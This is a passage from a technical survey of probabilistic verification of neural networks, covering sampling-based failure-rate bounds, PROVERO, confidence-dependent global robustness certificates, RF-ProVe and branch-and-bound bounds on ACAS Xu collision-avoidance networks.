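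$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln r - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This would give an estimate even for radii so small that no image in the sample fails there.

The tests are too weak to support much extrapolation. They measure the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. With about 96 images on each side, the training and test distributions would have to differ by almost 20 percentage points at some radius for the difference to be significant. The radii also weren't log-normal for most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, which are the networks people would want to certify. Rare failures depend on the far lower tail of the distribution, where there is hardly any data. In a sample of 100 images, the smallest radius is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below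 the mean on the logarithmic scale, while a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to six standard deviations below it.

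## Large image classifiers: combining random samples with proofs

Exact verifiers struggle with networks that classify ordinary photographs, but anyone who can run such a network can test it on random inputs. The $3/n$ rule, which gave a limit on the failure rate on MNIST after a test found no failures, works for any network, any property and any distribution one can sample from. Researchers have built verifiers on this idea for networks with tens of millions of neurons.

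### A guarantee with two numbers

The guarantee has the form "with confidence $1-\delta$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs violates the property". (From here on, $\varepsilon$ is a share of inputs, and $r$ is the radius of a neighbourhood.) The calculation behind the $3/n$ rule works for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so $n$ independent draws without a violation are enough if

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

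Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the required sample size, while cutting $\delta$ from 1% to one in a billion multiplies it by only 4.5. The number of pixels or neurons does not appear in the formula, so a large network needs no more draws than a small one, although each draw takes longer to evaluate.

A related method, conformal prediction, combines the two numbers into one probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its uses in verification. Suppose we compute the largest safe radius for 999 random digits. A new digit from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the probability that its radius is below all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. The two-number guarantee needs 2,995 digits for $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and 95% confidence. Conformal prediction needs fewer because its 0.1% is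 an average over all possible samples. For about 37% of samples of 999 digits, more than 0.1% of new digits have a radius below the smallest one in the sample.

### PROVERO: sampling until the answer is clear

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, introduced PROVERO, a program that compares a violation probability $p$ with a threshold $\theta$. The user also chooses a tolerance $\eta$ and an error probability $\delta$. PROVERO then meets two conditions:

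- If $p \le \theta$, it returns "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- If $p > \theta + \eta$, it returns "no" with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Either answer is allowed when $p$ is between $\theta$ and $\theta+\eta$, so a "yes" is evidence only that $p \le \theta+\eta$. Some of the experiments use a tolerance $\eta$ ten times as large as the threshold $\theta$, and a "yes" in those is evidence only that $p \le 11\theta$.

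In the main application, the inputs are drawn uniformly from all alterations of one test image within radius $r$, and the property is that the label stays the same. Baluta and colleagues call the resulting $p$ the adversarial density, which is the share of the neighbourhood that the network labels differently.

The obvious method is to fix the number of samples in advance and compare the observed share with the threshold. With standard bounds, this takes $12\ln(1/\delta)/\eta^2$ samples. For $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is over 55 million, or more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for a 152-layer network. The method draws them all even if the true share is 0.3, which a few hundred samples would clearly distinguish from 0.1.

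PROVERO avoids this by trying easier questions first. Its basic step takes two values $\theta_1 < \theta_2$, draws

$$N = \frac{\left(\sqrt{3\theta_1} + \sqrt{2\theta_2}\right)^2}{(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples, and checks on which side of a cutoff between the two values the observed share falls. The distance between the two values largely determines the cost. At $\delta = 0.01$, telling 0.15 from 0.25 takes about 870 samples, and telling 0.1 from 0.101 takes 4.6 million.

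For the example above, PROVERO starts with the interval from 0 to 0.1, where a low observed share proves that $p$ is below the threshold. It then tests the interval from 0.101 to 1, where a high observed share refutes that claim. If neither test settles the question, it halves both intervals, keeping the ends next to the threshold, and tries again. It runs the test of 0.1 against 0.101, which needs many samples, only when the intervals have shrunk to the tolerance. If the true share is 0.3, Baluta and colleagues give a total of 4,246 samples.

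Testing the data repeatedly gives more chances for a false result, so PROVERO divides $\delta$ among the tests. In this example, it runs at most about 20 tests, and each is allowed an error probability of about 0.05%, so the total is at most 1% no matter when the program stops.

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 MNIST classifiers with 3,010 to 88,500 hidden neurons. They also ran it on five well-known classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden neurons for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. PROVERO reached an answer within the time limit in more than 95% of MNIST cases and more than 98% of ImageNet cases. On MNIST, with $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.001$, it used about 80,000 samples and 30 seconds per image. For VGG-16, with both values at 0.001, it used about 660,000 samples, which takes a little over half an hour at the reported speed of 0.003 seconds per sample.

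These numbers are far below the fixed-size method's 55 million, but that method is a weak baseline. For the MNIST settings, one could draw 10,600 samples and return "yes" if at most four violate the property. A binomial calculation shows that this rule meets both conditions at $\delta = 0.01$.

### What a low density leaves open

Baluta and colleagues compared PROVERO with ERAN, then one of the most scalable sound verifiers. ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the MNIST networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the images once $r$ exceeded 0.05. PROVERO decided over 95% of the cases ERAN left undecided, and it returned "yes" for every image ERAN proved robust. The comparison used ERAN's fastest analysis, which is incomplete, rather than the slower ones that call a mixed-integer solver, so it shows little about how exact verifiers would have done on the smaller networks.

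The two programs also prove different things. ERAN proves that a neighbourhood contains no adversarial examples, whereas a neighbourhood can pass PROVERO's test even if it contains many. This difference is large in high dimensions. For a linear classifier on 784 pixels whose weights all have the same size, fewer than 0.1% of random alterations change the label up to a radius almost 16 times the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This is because an attacker shifts every pixel in the harmful direction, while random shifts mostly cancel out.

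Density is the right quantity if the alterations are random, as with sensor noise. It also matters for randomised smoothing, a defence that labels an image by a vote over many noisy copies. It can also roughly rank images by how hard they are to attack. For each image, Baluta and colleagues searched for the largest radius at which the density stays below 0.1%. Across images, this radius had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest change that a standard gradient-based attack needed.

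### From one image to the whole distribution

A PROVERO certificate of this kind belongs to one image, just like a certificate from an exact verifier. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead defined robustness over the input distribution itself. Their definition, probabilistic robustness, draws two inputs $x$ and $x'$ independently from the distribution $D$ and requires

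$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\Big[\,\|f(x')-f(x)\| \le k\,\|x'-x\| \;\Big|\; \|x'-x\| \le r\Big] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Among pairs of inputs within $r$ of each other, all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ must have outputs at most $k$ times as far apart as the inputs. This definition ignores close pairs that would almost never occur in use. Mangal and colleagues consider this reasonable when nobody is attacking the network.

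To check the condition, the method places two copies of the network side by side, so that a pair of inputs becomes a single input to the double network. It then works backwards from the outputs to find a set of polyhedra certain to contain every violating pair. These polyhedra also contain pairs that satisfy the condition, so the method samples inside each one to estimate how much of it violates the condition, weights the results by $D$, and adds them up. This is importance sampling, which draws more often where the event of interest is likely and then corrects for the uneven sampling. The backward analysis proves that there are no violations outside the polyhedra, so the method doesn't need to sample there.

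The 2019 paper contains no experiments. Its algorithm also compares the estimated total directly with $\varepsilon$, without a margin for sampling error, so as written it lacks even a probabilistic guarantee of soundness. The definition is awkward for images because even the closest two MNIST test images are 0.33 apart, so for any small $r$ the probability would describe pairs of images that hardly ever occur.

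It is easier to draw one input from $D$ and examine its neighbourhood. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* bounds the probability of robustness for a random input and a random alteration, using either samples alone or samples together with methods that check single inputs. If the check is an exact verifier, the procedure is short:

1. Fix the network, the radius and the number of draws.
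2. Draw the inputs independently from $D$.
3. Run the verifier on the neighbourhood of each one.
4. Count every neighbourhood that the verifier does not prove robust as a failure.

If 3,000 draws produce no failures, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of inputs from $D$ are non-robust. Timeouts loosen this bound but leave it valid. With ten timeouts among the 3,000 draws, the bound rises to about 0.57%.

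Plain testing of the same 3,000 inputs would also give an upper bound of 0.1%, but only on the rate of wrong labels for the inputs themselves. The verifier covers every alteration within $r$, including the rare ones that PROVERO's inner samples would miss. As with the MNIST test set, the verifier does not reduce the statistical error. The hybrid is also still limited in the size of network it can handle, because the verifier has to finish on nearly all of the sampled inputs.

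### Robustness that depends on confidence

No useful network can be robust everywhere. Inputs close to the border between two classes change label after a tiny alteration, and the only way to avoid such borders is to give every input the same label. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, therefore require robustness only where the network is confident, meaning that its score for the chosen class, rescaled so that all scores add up to 1, is at least $\kappa$. If at least a share $p_{\min}$ of inputs is that confident, their guarantee reads

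$$\Pr\big[\text{safe radius of } X < \rho \;\big|\; \text{confidence at } X \ge \kappa\big] < \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

It holds for all values of $\rho$ and $\kappa$ for which the sample contains no counterexample, as long as enough sampled inputs reach $\kappa$. Users can therefore choose the radius after seeing the data.

To get this, Blohm and colleagues plot each sampled input as a point in a plane, with the network's confidence on one axis and the largest safe radius on the other. The counterexamples for a given $\rho$ and $\kappa$ are the points in the quadrant where the radius is below $\rho$ and the confidence is at least $\kappa$. With high probability, a large enough random sample is an $\varepsilon$-net, meaning that it has a point in every quadrant whose probability is at least $\varepsilon$. Any quadrant without a sampled point must then have a probability below $\varepsilon$.

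The required sample size depends on the complexity of the family of quadrants, not on the number of pixels, because the images are already represented as points in a plane. For $\varepsilon = 0.0025$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it is 31,635 inputs. This is about 15 times the roughly 2,100 inputs that would be enough for a single quadrant fixed in advance, because the larger sample allows the quadrant to be chosen later.

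The result is a staircase-shaped curve that gives, for each confidence level, the smallest safe radius among sampled inputs with at least that confidence. For a new image, one runs the network and looks up the radius for its confidence, without running the verifier again. The probability that a new image falls below the curve is at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of steps. The curves in the experiments had between 3 and 60 steps.

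Blohm and colleagues did 230 runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters, and compared each curve with 10,000 test images. Only 80 runs, all on MNIST, used a sound verifier, which was based on bound propagation. The other 150 used a gradient-based attack and took the distance to the first adversarial example it found as the safe radius. Since the attack may miss closer examples, these runs bound how often the attack succeeds and do not prove robustness. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs (78 of the 80 with the verifier and 133 of the 150 with the attack), though the attack runs also had a stricter target (1% instead of 5%).

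The more serious weakness is the source of the samples. The attack runs needed 989,534 images each, far more than either dataset contains, so Blohm and colleagues picked images from a validation set of some 10,000 and added random noise. The theorem then applies to noisy validation images. They also prove a version for distribution shift, in which the bound becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon + \Lambda}{p_{\min} - \Lambda},$$

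where $\Lambda$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With the settings of the attack runs, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $p_{\min} = 0.01$, a distance of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and at 0.005 it exceeds 100%. The true distance is probably close to 1 for MNIST, because ordinary digits have hundreds of perfectly black pixels and the noise disturbs nearly all noisy copies somewhere in that background. The 211 successes are good empirical evidence that the curves carry over to real test images, but the theorem does not explain them. Another way to get unlimited samples is to draw them from a generator, as *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) does, which raises the same question about how well the generator matches real inputs.

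### RF-ProVe: regions instead of a percentage

A violation probability does not show where the violations are. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) use samples to find regions of the input space where a property holds almost everywhere. Their program, RF-ProVe, draws 20,000 inputs uniformly, runs the network on each, and trains a set of shallow decision trees to predict which inputs have the property. A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so each leaf is a box. RF-ProVe collects the boxes whose training points all have the property.

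Such a box may look clean only because few points landed in it. RF-ProVe therefore draws

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}$$

fresh points inside the box and discards the box if any of them lacks the property. This is the zero-failure rule again, with $R = 1-\varepsilon$. For $\delta = 0.001$ and $R = 0.995$, it takes 1,379 points to show that at least 99.5% of the box's volume has the property.

Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with an exact method and with PREMAP, which returns only regions proved correct. The table gives their results for an aircraft collision-avoidance network (VCAS) and an aerospace control task (Dubinsrejoin), both with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage is the estimated share of the correct region that the boxes include.

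| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Wrongly included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The fresh samples are essential. Without them, the wrongly included share on Dubinsrejoin was 3.4%.

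The stated confidence applies to each box separately. With 1,024 candidate boxes, the chance that at least one bad box is accepted could be large, and correcting for this would double the number of points per box to about 2,800. RF-ProVe also skips drawing new points when a box already contains enough training points, even though those points helped select the box. Both problems are easy to fix and probably had little effect here, because the measured errors are so low.

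The method does not extend to images. Marzari and colleagues left them out because a box in pixel space has no useful meaning for safety, and the theoretical coverage guarantee requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even with four inputs, the paper's settings would require more than a billion samples, so the coverage figures come from a separate random sample.

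### Sampling or sound bounds

Sampling scales to large networks and does not require access to the weights of a commercial model. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and then certify AI systems by sampling. They write that exact methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, which is too pessimistic, since Tjeng and colleagues had already used them on networks with over 100,000. But a regulator who can only query a model cannot use exact methods.

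The recommended tool, RoMA, alters an input at random many times and records the highest score of any wrong label each time. It fits a bell curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that a wrong label's score exceeds a chosen limit. On aircraft networks with 300 neurons, where exact counting is possible, RoMA came within 1% of the true probability in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

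That accuracy is of little use for rare failures. Levy and Perl borrow their target from aviation, where a critical function may fail at most once in a billion hours, and apply it to an emergency braking system. Their method bounds the average over images with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. They note that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not give the number. For a margin of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, it is $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images, which would take about 73,000 years to process at a million images per second. The zero-failure rule would need only 4.6 billion images, but that is still a great many independent road scenes. Fitting a bell curve needs far fewer samples, but it assumes that the curve's shape holds where there are no data.

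*Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves that any method based on independent draws needs on the order of $1/\nu$ samples to detect violations that occur with probability $\nu$. Importance sampling avoids this limit by drawing from a different distribution, but it requires knowing roughly where the failures are. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting such methods to language models as an open challenge. A sound method can rule out violations in an entire region, however improbable they are, which seems to be the strongest reason to prefer one where feasible.

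Boetius and colleagues give another reason. They prefer bounds that hold with certainty to confidence intervals in high-risk uses such as medicine and autonomous driving. This objection is weak if the test is run properly and only once, because a tiny $\delta$ takes little extra sampling. It is stronger when people repeat the test, because each attempt gives a bad network another chance to pass by luck, whereas repeating a valid proof cannot make a false statement pass.

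The certainty of a proof also depends on the software that produces it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier programs for certifying robustness were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. Some relied on an approximation algorithm that doesn't guarantee a valid bound. Such errors are hard to notice because the usual benchmarks don't come with correct answers. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, constructed questions with known answers and used them to test five leading verifiers. A sampling method has very simple code and a known error probability, while nobody can quantify the chance of a bug in a complex verifier.

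Samples can also guide a proof without weakening it. Li and colleagues use samples to locate the border between safe and unsafe inputs and to decide where to cut the input space, but they count a piece as safe or unsafe only after proving that it is. An unlucky sample leads to poor cuts and a longer running time, but the final bounds remain valid.

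## ACAS Xu: bounding a failure probability by cutting the input space into boxes

Guaranteed bounds on a violation probability are feasible when a network has only a few inputs. The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks, each with five inputs, six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs. The inputs are the distance, direction, heading and speed of another aircraft, called the intruder, and the speed of one's own aircraft. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The network chooses the advice with the lowest score, unlike the classifiers discussed so far, which choose the highest. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks runs. In the name $N_{4,3}$,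 the 4 stands for the previous advice and the 3 for the time.

Guy Katz and colleagues wrote a set of safety properties for these networks when they introduced the verifier Reluplex. Property $\phi_2$ applies when the intruder is at least 17 km away and flies at no more than 66 km/h, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,256 km/h or more, for any directions and headings. In this region, "clear of conflict", the advisory to do nothing, must not have the highest of the five scores, which marks the worst option. A violation would not cause a collision but could cause an unnecessary turn.

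The property applies to 36 of the networks, and at least 31 of them violate it somewhere. The share of the region on which each network violates it is more informative than this count.

### Adding up the boxes

Boetius and colleagues developed an algorithm that bounds this share from both sides. They published the final version in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2025). It computes bounds $\ell \le p \le u$ on a probability of the form

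$$p = \Pr_{X \sim P}\left[\, g(X) \ge 0 \,\right].$$

For $\phi_2$, let $g(x)$ be the score for "clear of conflict" minus the highest of the other four scores. Then $g(x) \ge 0$ means the network violates the property at $x$, and $p$ is the probability of a violation.

The algorithm starts with $\ell = 0$, $u = 1$ and a list of undecided boxes that contains only the whole input region. It then repeats these steps:

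1. Take the undecided box $B$ with the greatest probability $P(B)$.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on $g$ over the box, using CROWN.
3. If the lower bound is at least 0, then $g \ge 0$ everywhere in the box. Add $P(B)$ to $\ell$ and drop the box.
4. If the upper bound is below 0, then $g < 0$ everywhere in the box. Subtract $P(B)$ from $u$ and drop the box.
5. Otherwise, cut the box in two along one coordinate and put both halves on the list.

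This is the branch and bound of ordinary verifiers, except that it does not stop at a counterexample and it keeps running totals of the probability proved safe and the probability proved unsafe. The difference $u - \ell$ equals the total probability of the undecided boxes, so the algorithm takes the most probable box first, as settling it would narrow the range the most. In practice, it processes many boxes at once, because CROWN can bound a batch in parallel.

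The method uses boxes because their probabilities are easy to compute. If the inputs are independent, $P(B)$ is the product of the probabilities of the box's sides, and for a uniform distribution it is the box's share of the volume. For correlated normal inputs, the algorithm cuts up a space of independent normal variables, and a linear layer added in front of the network turns these into the correlated inputs. If an input has no upper limit, the algorithm cuts at points that double each time, so the unbounded piece soon has very little probability. The same algorithm can also check fairness conditions that compare several probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) deals with input distributions that are only partly known.

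### The toy network with a uniform input

The toy network from the beginning computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the absolute value of $x$. If $x$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the probability that $y \le 0.6$ is exactly 0.6. Here $g(x) = 0.6 - y$, and interval arithmetic is enough to bound $g$.

On the full range, interval arithmetic gives $y \in [0, 2]$, which decides nothing. After a cut at 0, both halves give $[0, 1]$ and are still undecided. The next cuts, at $\pm\tfrac12$, settle the two inner pieces, because $y$ is at most 0.5 there. Each inner piece has a probability of 0.25, so $\ell$ rises to 0.5. The two outer pieces remain undecided, and the algorithm continues with them:

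| Width of the smallest boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1/16 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |

At every width, only the two boxes that contain $0.6$ and $-0.6$ are undecided. Their total probability equals the width of one box, so each round of cuts halves the gap between the bounds. Only one bound moves in each round, and which one depends on which side of the cut $0.6$ lies on.

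The algorithm bounds 19 boxes to reach a width of 1/16, whereas a regular grid of that width has 32. For a width of 1/1024, the algorithm needs 43 boxes and the grid 2,048. The algorithm needs fewer because most of the input range lies far from $\pm 0.6$, where a few large boxes are enough.

### Why the bounds are valid and when they meet

The algorithm is sound if its bounds on $g$ are valid. Every box counted in $\ell$ then lies inside the set where $g \ge 0$, and every box subtracted from $u$ lies outside it. The boxes overlap at most along their edges, which have zero probability under a continuous distribution, so the algorithm never counts any probability twice. The true probability therefore always lies between $\ell$ and $u$, and one can stop the program at any time and use its current bounds. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues note that a practical tool should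 allow for rounding errors when it adds up probabilities, which theirs does not yet do.

The bounds also converge to $p$ if four conditions hold:

- The bounds on $g$ become exact as a box shrinks to a point.
- The algorithm keeps cutting every coordinate, so that boxes shrink in all directions.
- Every undecided box with positive probability eventually gets its turn.
- The probability that $g(X)$ is exactly 0 is zero.

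Interval arithmetic satisfies the condition on the bounds. Cutting each side of a region into $M$ equal pieces reduces the total overestimate to at most a constant divided by $M$. Boetius and colleagues prove that CROWN satisfies the condition too. Selecting the most probable box first ensures that every box is eventually selected, because the boxes ahead of it are split into less and less probable pieces until it is the most probable one left.

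A ReLU network can fail the condition on $g(X) = 0$ because its output may be constant over a whole region, for example where all its neurons are off. If that constant is exactly at the threshold, the boxes there might stay undecided forever. Moving the threshold slightly solves the problem. Similarly, if $p$ exactly equals some limit, the bounds converge to that limit without ever establishing whether $p$ is at most the limit.

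The simplest way to meet the condition on cutting every coordinate is to cut the longest side of each box, but the experiments use a rule that Boetius and colleagues found more efficient. It tries a cut along each coordinate, uses interval arithmetic to estimate how much the bounds on $g$ would improve, and picks the best. This rule does not meet the condition, because it could in principle neglect one coordinate forever. A mixture that cuts the longest side every few rounds restores the guarantee and performs about as well. The bounds are valid under any of these rules, and the choice affects only how fast they improve.

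### How often the networks violate the property

Boetius and colleagues computed bounds for $\phi_2$ with inputs distributed uniformly over the region where it applies. They used a desktop computer with a four-core processor from 2013 and no graphics card. The table compares their results for three networks with those of two other programs. ProVe_SLR also uses branch and bound, but it continues until it has the exact violation rate. ε-ProVe uses random samples and gives an upper bound that holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

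| Result | $N_{4,3}$ | $N_{4,9}$ | $N_{5,8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| ProVe_SLR, exact rate | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min |
| ε-ProVe, upper bound | 3.61% in 65 s | 0.73% in 20 s | 4.52% in 57 s |

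All three exact rates lie within the bounds. The times for ProVe_SLR come from its developers, who had a much newer computer with a graphics card, so the speed advantage of the bounds is probably larger than it looks. Ten seconds is enough to prove that $N_{4,3}$ violates the property on less than 3% of the region, but ProVe_SLR is the better choice for anyone who needs the second decimal place. An exact answer is possible in finite time if the inputs lie on a finite grid, which is how Marzari and colleagues define the counting problem.

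Boetius and colleagues also compared their algorithm with ε-ProVe on all 36 networks, and the results were closer than on these three. Within a minute, their algorithm reached a tighter upper bound than ε-ProVe on 16 networks, and it was also faster on 13 of those. ε-ProVe had the tighter bound on the other 20. Its bounds for the three networks in the table were also tighter here than in the table, at 2.43%, 0.39% and 3.38%. ε-ProVe draws random samples, so its results presumably vary from run to run.

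ε-ProVe is also not the best that sampling can do if one only wants the violation rate. Running one of these networks on a million random inputs takes about 13 billion multiplications, which a desktop computer can do in seconds. For $N_{4,3}$, a million inputs would typically give an upper bound of about 1.47% with 99.9% confidence, compared with a sound upper bound of 1.75% after an hour. Certainty is expensive here, even for a network with 300 neurons. In return, the sound method shows where the violations are, because each refuted or proved box is a region in which every single input behaves the same way.

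Other properties are harder to bound. The property $\phi_7$ covers the whole input space of $N_{1,9}$ and forbids strong turns when the aircraft are far apart in altitude. After an hour, the algorithm had shown only that the violation probability is between 0% and 30.45%. For $\phi_8$ on $N_{2,9}$, the range was 0% to 15.23%.

### Small changes to one encounter

SpaceScanner, an earlier sound program, cuts the input space into polytopes instead of boxes. It runs the network on concrete inputs, records which neurons are on, and finds the polytope of all inputs that share this pattern. The network is linear on each polytope, so loose bounds cause no loss of precision, but there can be a great many polytopes and their volumes are hard to compute.

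SpaceScanner's developers used it to measure how stable the advice of $N_{1,1}$ is. They took 25 reference encounters, five for each piece of advice, and varied the intruder's distance and direction by up to 5% of their full range, about 3,000 feet and 18 degrees. They computed the probability of each of the five outputs for each encounter, for 125 problems in total. SpaceScanner took 33 minutes per problem on average. Boetius and colleagues repeated the experiment on a slower computer and stopped when their bounds were at most 0.1 percentage points apart. Their algorithm took 21 seconds per problem on average and 209 seconds at most.

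A factor of more than 90 is too large to be due to chance, although the comparison is not exact, because the original reference encounters came from training data that is not public and Boetius and colleagues drew new ones at random. The task is also much easier than $\phi_2$, because only two of the five inputs vary.

For all 25 reference encounters, "clear of conflict" was the most likely output, with a probability of at least 62%, even though 20 of the encounters belonged to other classes. This contradicts what SpaceScanner's developers had found. Boetius and colleagues point out that 25 encounters are too few to settle the matter. The bounds are certain only for the individual encounters, which were sampled at random.

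### Placing the cuts with regression trees

The algorithm cuts each box in the middle, regardless of where the border between safe and unsafe inputs lies. In the toy network, the border is at $\pm 0.6$. Four cuts at $\pm 0.599$ and $\pm 0.601$ would produce five boxes, and CROWN would settle all but the two around the border, which have a total probability of 0.2%. With repeated halving, the algorithm has to bound 39 boxes to do equally well.

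For a real network, nobody knows the border in advance, but random samples show roughly where it is. Li and colleagues' method, released in April 2026, uses these samples to choose the cuts. Their program also starts with the most probable undecided box. It draws points in the box (1,000 in the first round and 100 in later rounds) and runs the network on them. If it finds both safe and unsafe points, it discards most of those whose outputs are far from the safety threshold and draws new ones, so the sample concentrates near the border.

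The program then fits a regression tree, a decision tree that predicts a number, to the network's output. It places each cut so that the outputs vary as little as possible within each of the two parts, but it prefers to cut a box's long sides because CROWN's bounds are loose on long, thin boxes. The leaves of the tree are the new boxes, up to 32 for a tree of depth five. CROWN checks each one, and the program puts undecided boxes back on the list.

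The rule for placing cuts accounts for most of the improvement. It reduced the average gap between the bounds on ACAS Xu from 6.5 percentage points to about 3.4. Changing how the points were drawn made hardly any difference. On ACAS Xu, cutting the longest side at first and switching to the new rule only later worked best.

Li and colleagues compared their program with ProbStar, which carries the input set through the network layer by layer and splits it wherever a ReLU switches. ProbStar therefore works only for ReLU networks. The table gives the bounds on the probability that the network is safe and the running times of the parallel versions of both programs.

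| Network | Regression trees | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N_{1,6}$ | 98.47–100.00% | 47 s | 93.37–99.72% | 316 s |
| $N_{2,2}$ | 92.41–99.16% | 241 s | 89.25–98.04% | 430 s |
| $N_{2,9}$ | 95.40–99.99% | 249 s | 87.96–99.97% | 747 s |
| $N_{3,1}$ | 92.33–97.21% | 190 s | 91.39–96.95% | 274 s |
| $N_{3,6}$ | 91.50–98.22% | 360 s | 87.97–97.92% | 577 s |
| $N_{3,7}$ | 92.36–99.99% | 386 s | 91.16–99.77% | 465 s |
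| $N_{4,1}$ | 96.17–100.00% | 155 s | 91.50–99.90% | 347 s |
| $N_{4,7}$ | 91.34–97.93% | 382 s | 87.85–97.92% | 436 s |
| $N_{5,3}$ | 97.34–100.00% | 81 s | 95.40–100.00% | 145 s |

The regression trees give a narrower range for every network and take less time. Some of the speed comes from hardware, since ProbStar can run in parallel only on a CPU and the regression trees used a GPU. Without parallel computing, the regression trees were still 2 to 23 times faster. Li and colleagues chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on $N_{1,6}$, so the first row probably overstates how well their method performs.

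ProbStar has the tighter upper bound in eight of the nine rows. Both programs are sound, so anyone who runs both can keep the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound. For $N_{2,2}$, this gives a range of 92.41% to 98.04%, which is narrower than either program's own range.

These figures are not comparable with the violation rates for $\phi_2$ above, because the input distributions differ and the property is stated differently. Li and colleagues describe it as forbidding "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score, which would make it the network's advice, whereas $\phi_2$ forbids it from having the highest.

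### Why plain branch and bound timed out

Li and colleagues also tested plain branch and bound, citing the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, and it timed out after two hours on all nine networks. This seems to contradict the earlier paper, in which the algorithm produced useful bounds after ten seconds, but the experiments differ in three ways.

The later experiment used a Gaussian input distribution and the earlier one used a uniform distribution over the $\phi_2$ region, so the algorithm had to concentrate on different parts of the input space. The plain version also always cut each box's longest side, while Boetius and colleagues used interval arithmetic to find the most useful cut. The comparison therefore shows that regression trees beat the simplest splitting rule, but not whether they beat the better rule based on interval arithmetic.

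The stopping rule probably matters most. Boetius and colleagues stopped after a fixed time and reported their current bounds. Li and colleagues let each program run until no undecided box had a probability above $10^{-5}$, and recorded any run that took longer than two hours as a timeout, without bounds. The algorithm has valid bounds throughout a run, so it also had bounds for the runs with empty rows in their table.

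Another experiment confirms this. They trained networks with a smooth activation function (tanh) to imitate the ACAS Xu networks, ran both programs for at most 1,800 seconds, and this time recorded the bounds. Plain branch and bound finished early on two of the nine networks and left gaps of 4 to 23 percentage points between the lower and upper bounds on the other seven. For the imitation of $N_{3,6}$, it bounded the probability of safety between 77% and 100%, while the regression trees bounded it between 93% and 99.8%. The trees are clearly better than longest-side splitting, but only in degree.

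The rule of $10^{-5}$ per box is also a poor guide to the final accuracy, because thousands of boxes can remain undecided. The gap of 6.75 percentage points for $N_{2,2}$ implies at least 6,750 undecided boxes.

### The cost of more inputs

A rough calculation shows how the cost grows with the number of inputs $d$. Suppose that the undecided boxes are small cubes with sides of length $w$. They lie along the border where $g = 0$, which is a surface with $d-1$ dimensions, so their number is proportional to $w^{-(d-1)}$. Each has a volume of $w^d$. The gap between the bounds is therefore proportional to $w$, and

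$$\text{number of boxes} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{1}{u-\ell}\right)^{d-1}.$$

For the toy network, $d = 1$, and the number of undecided boxes stays at two however small the gap becomes. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, halving the gap takes $2^4 = 16$ times as many boxes.
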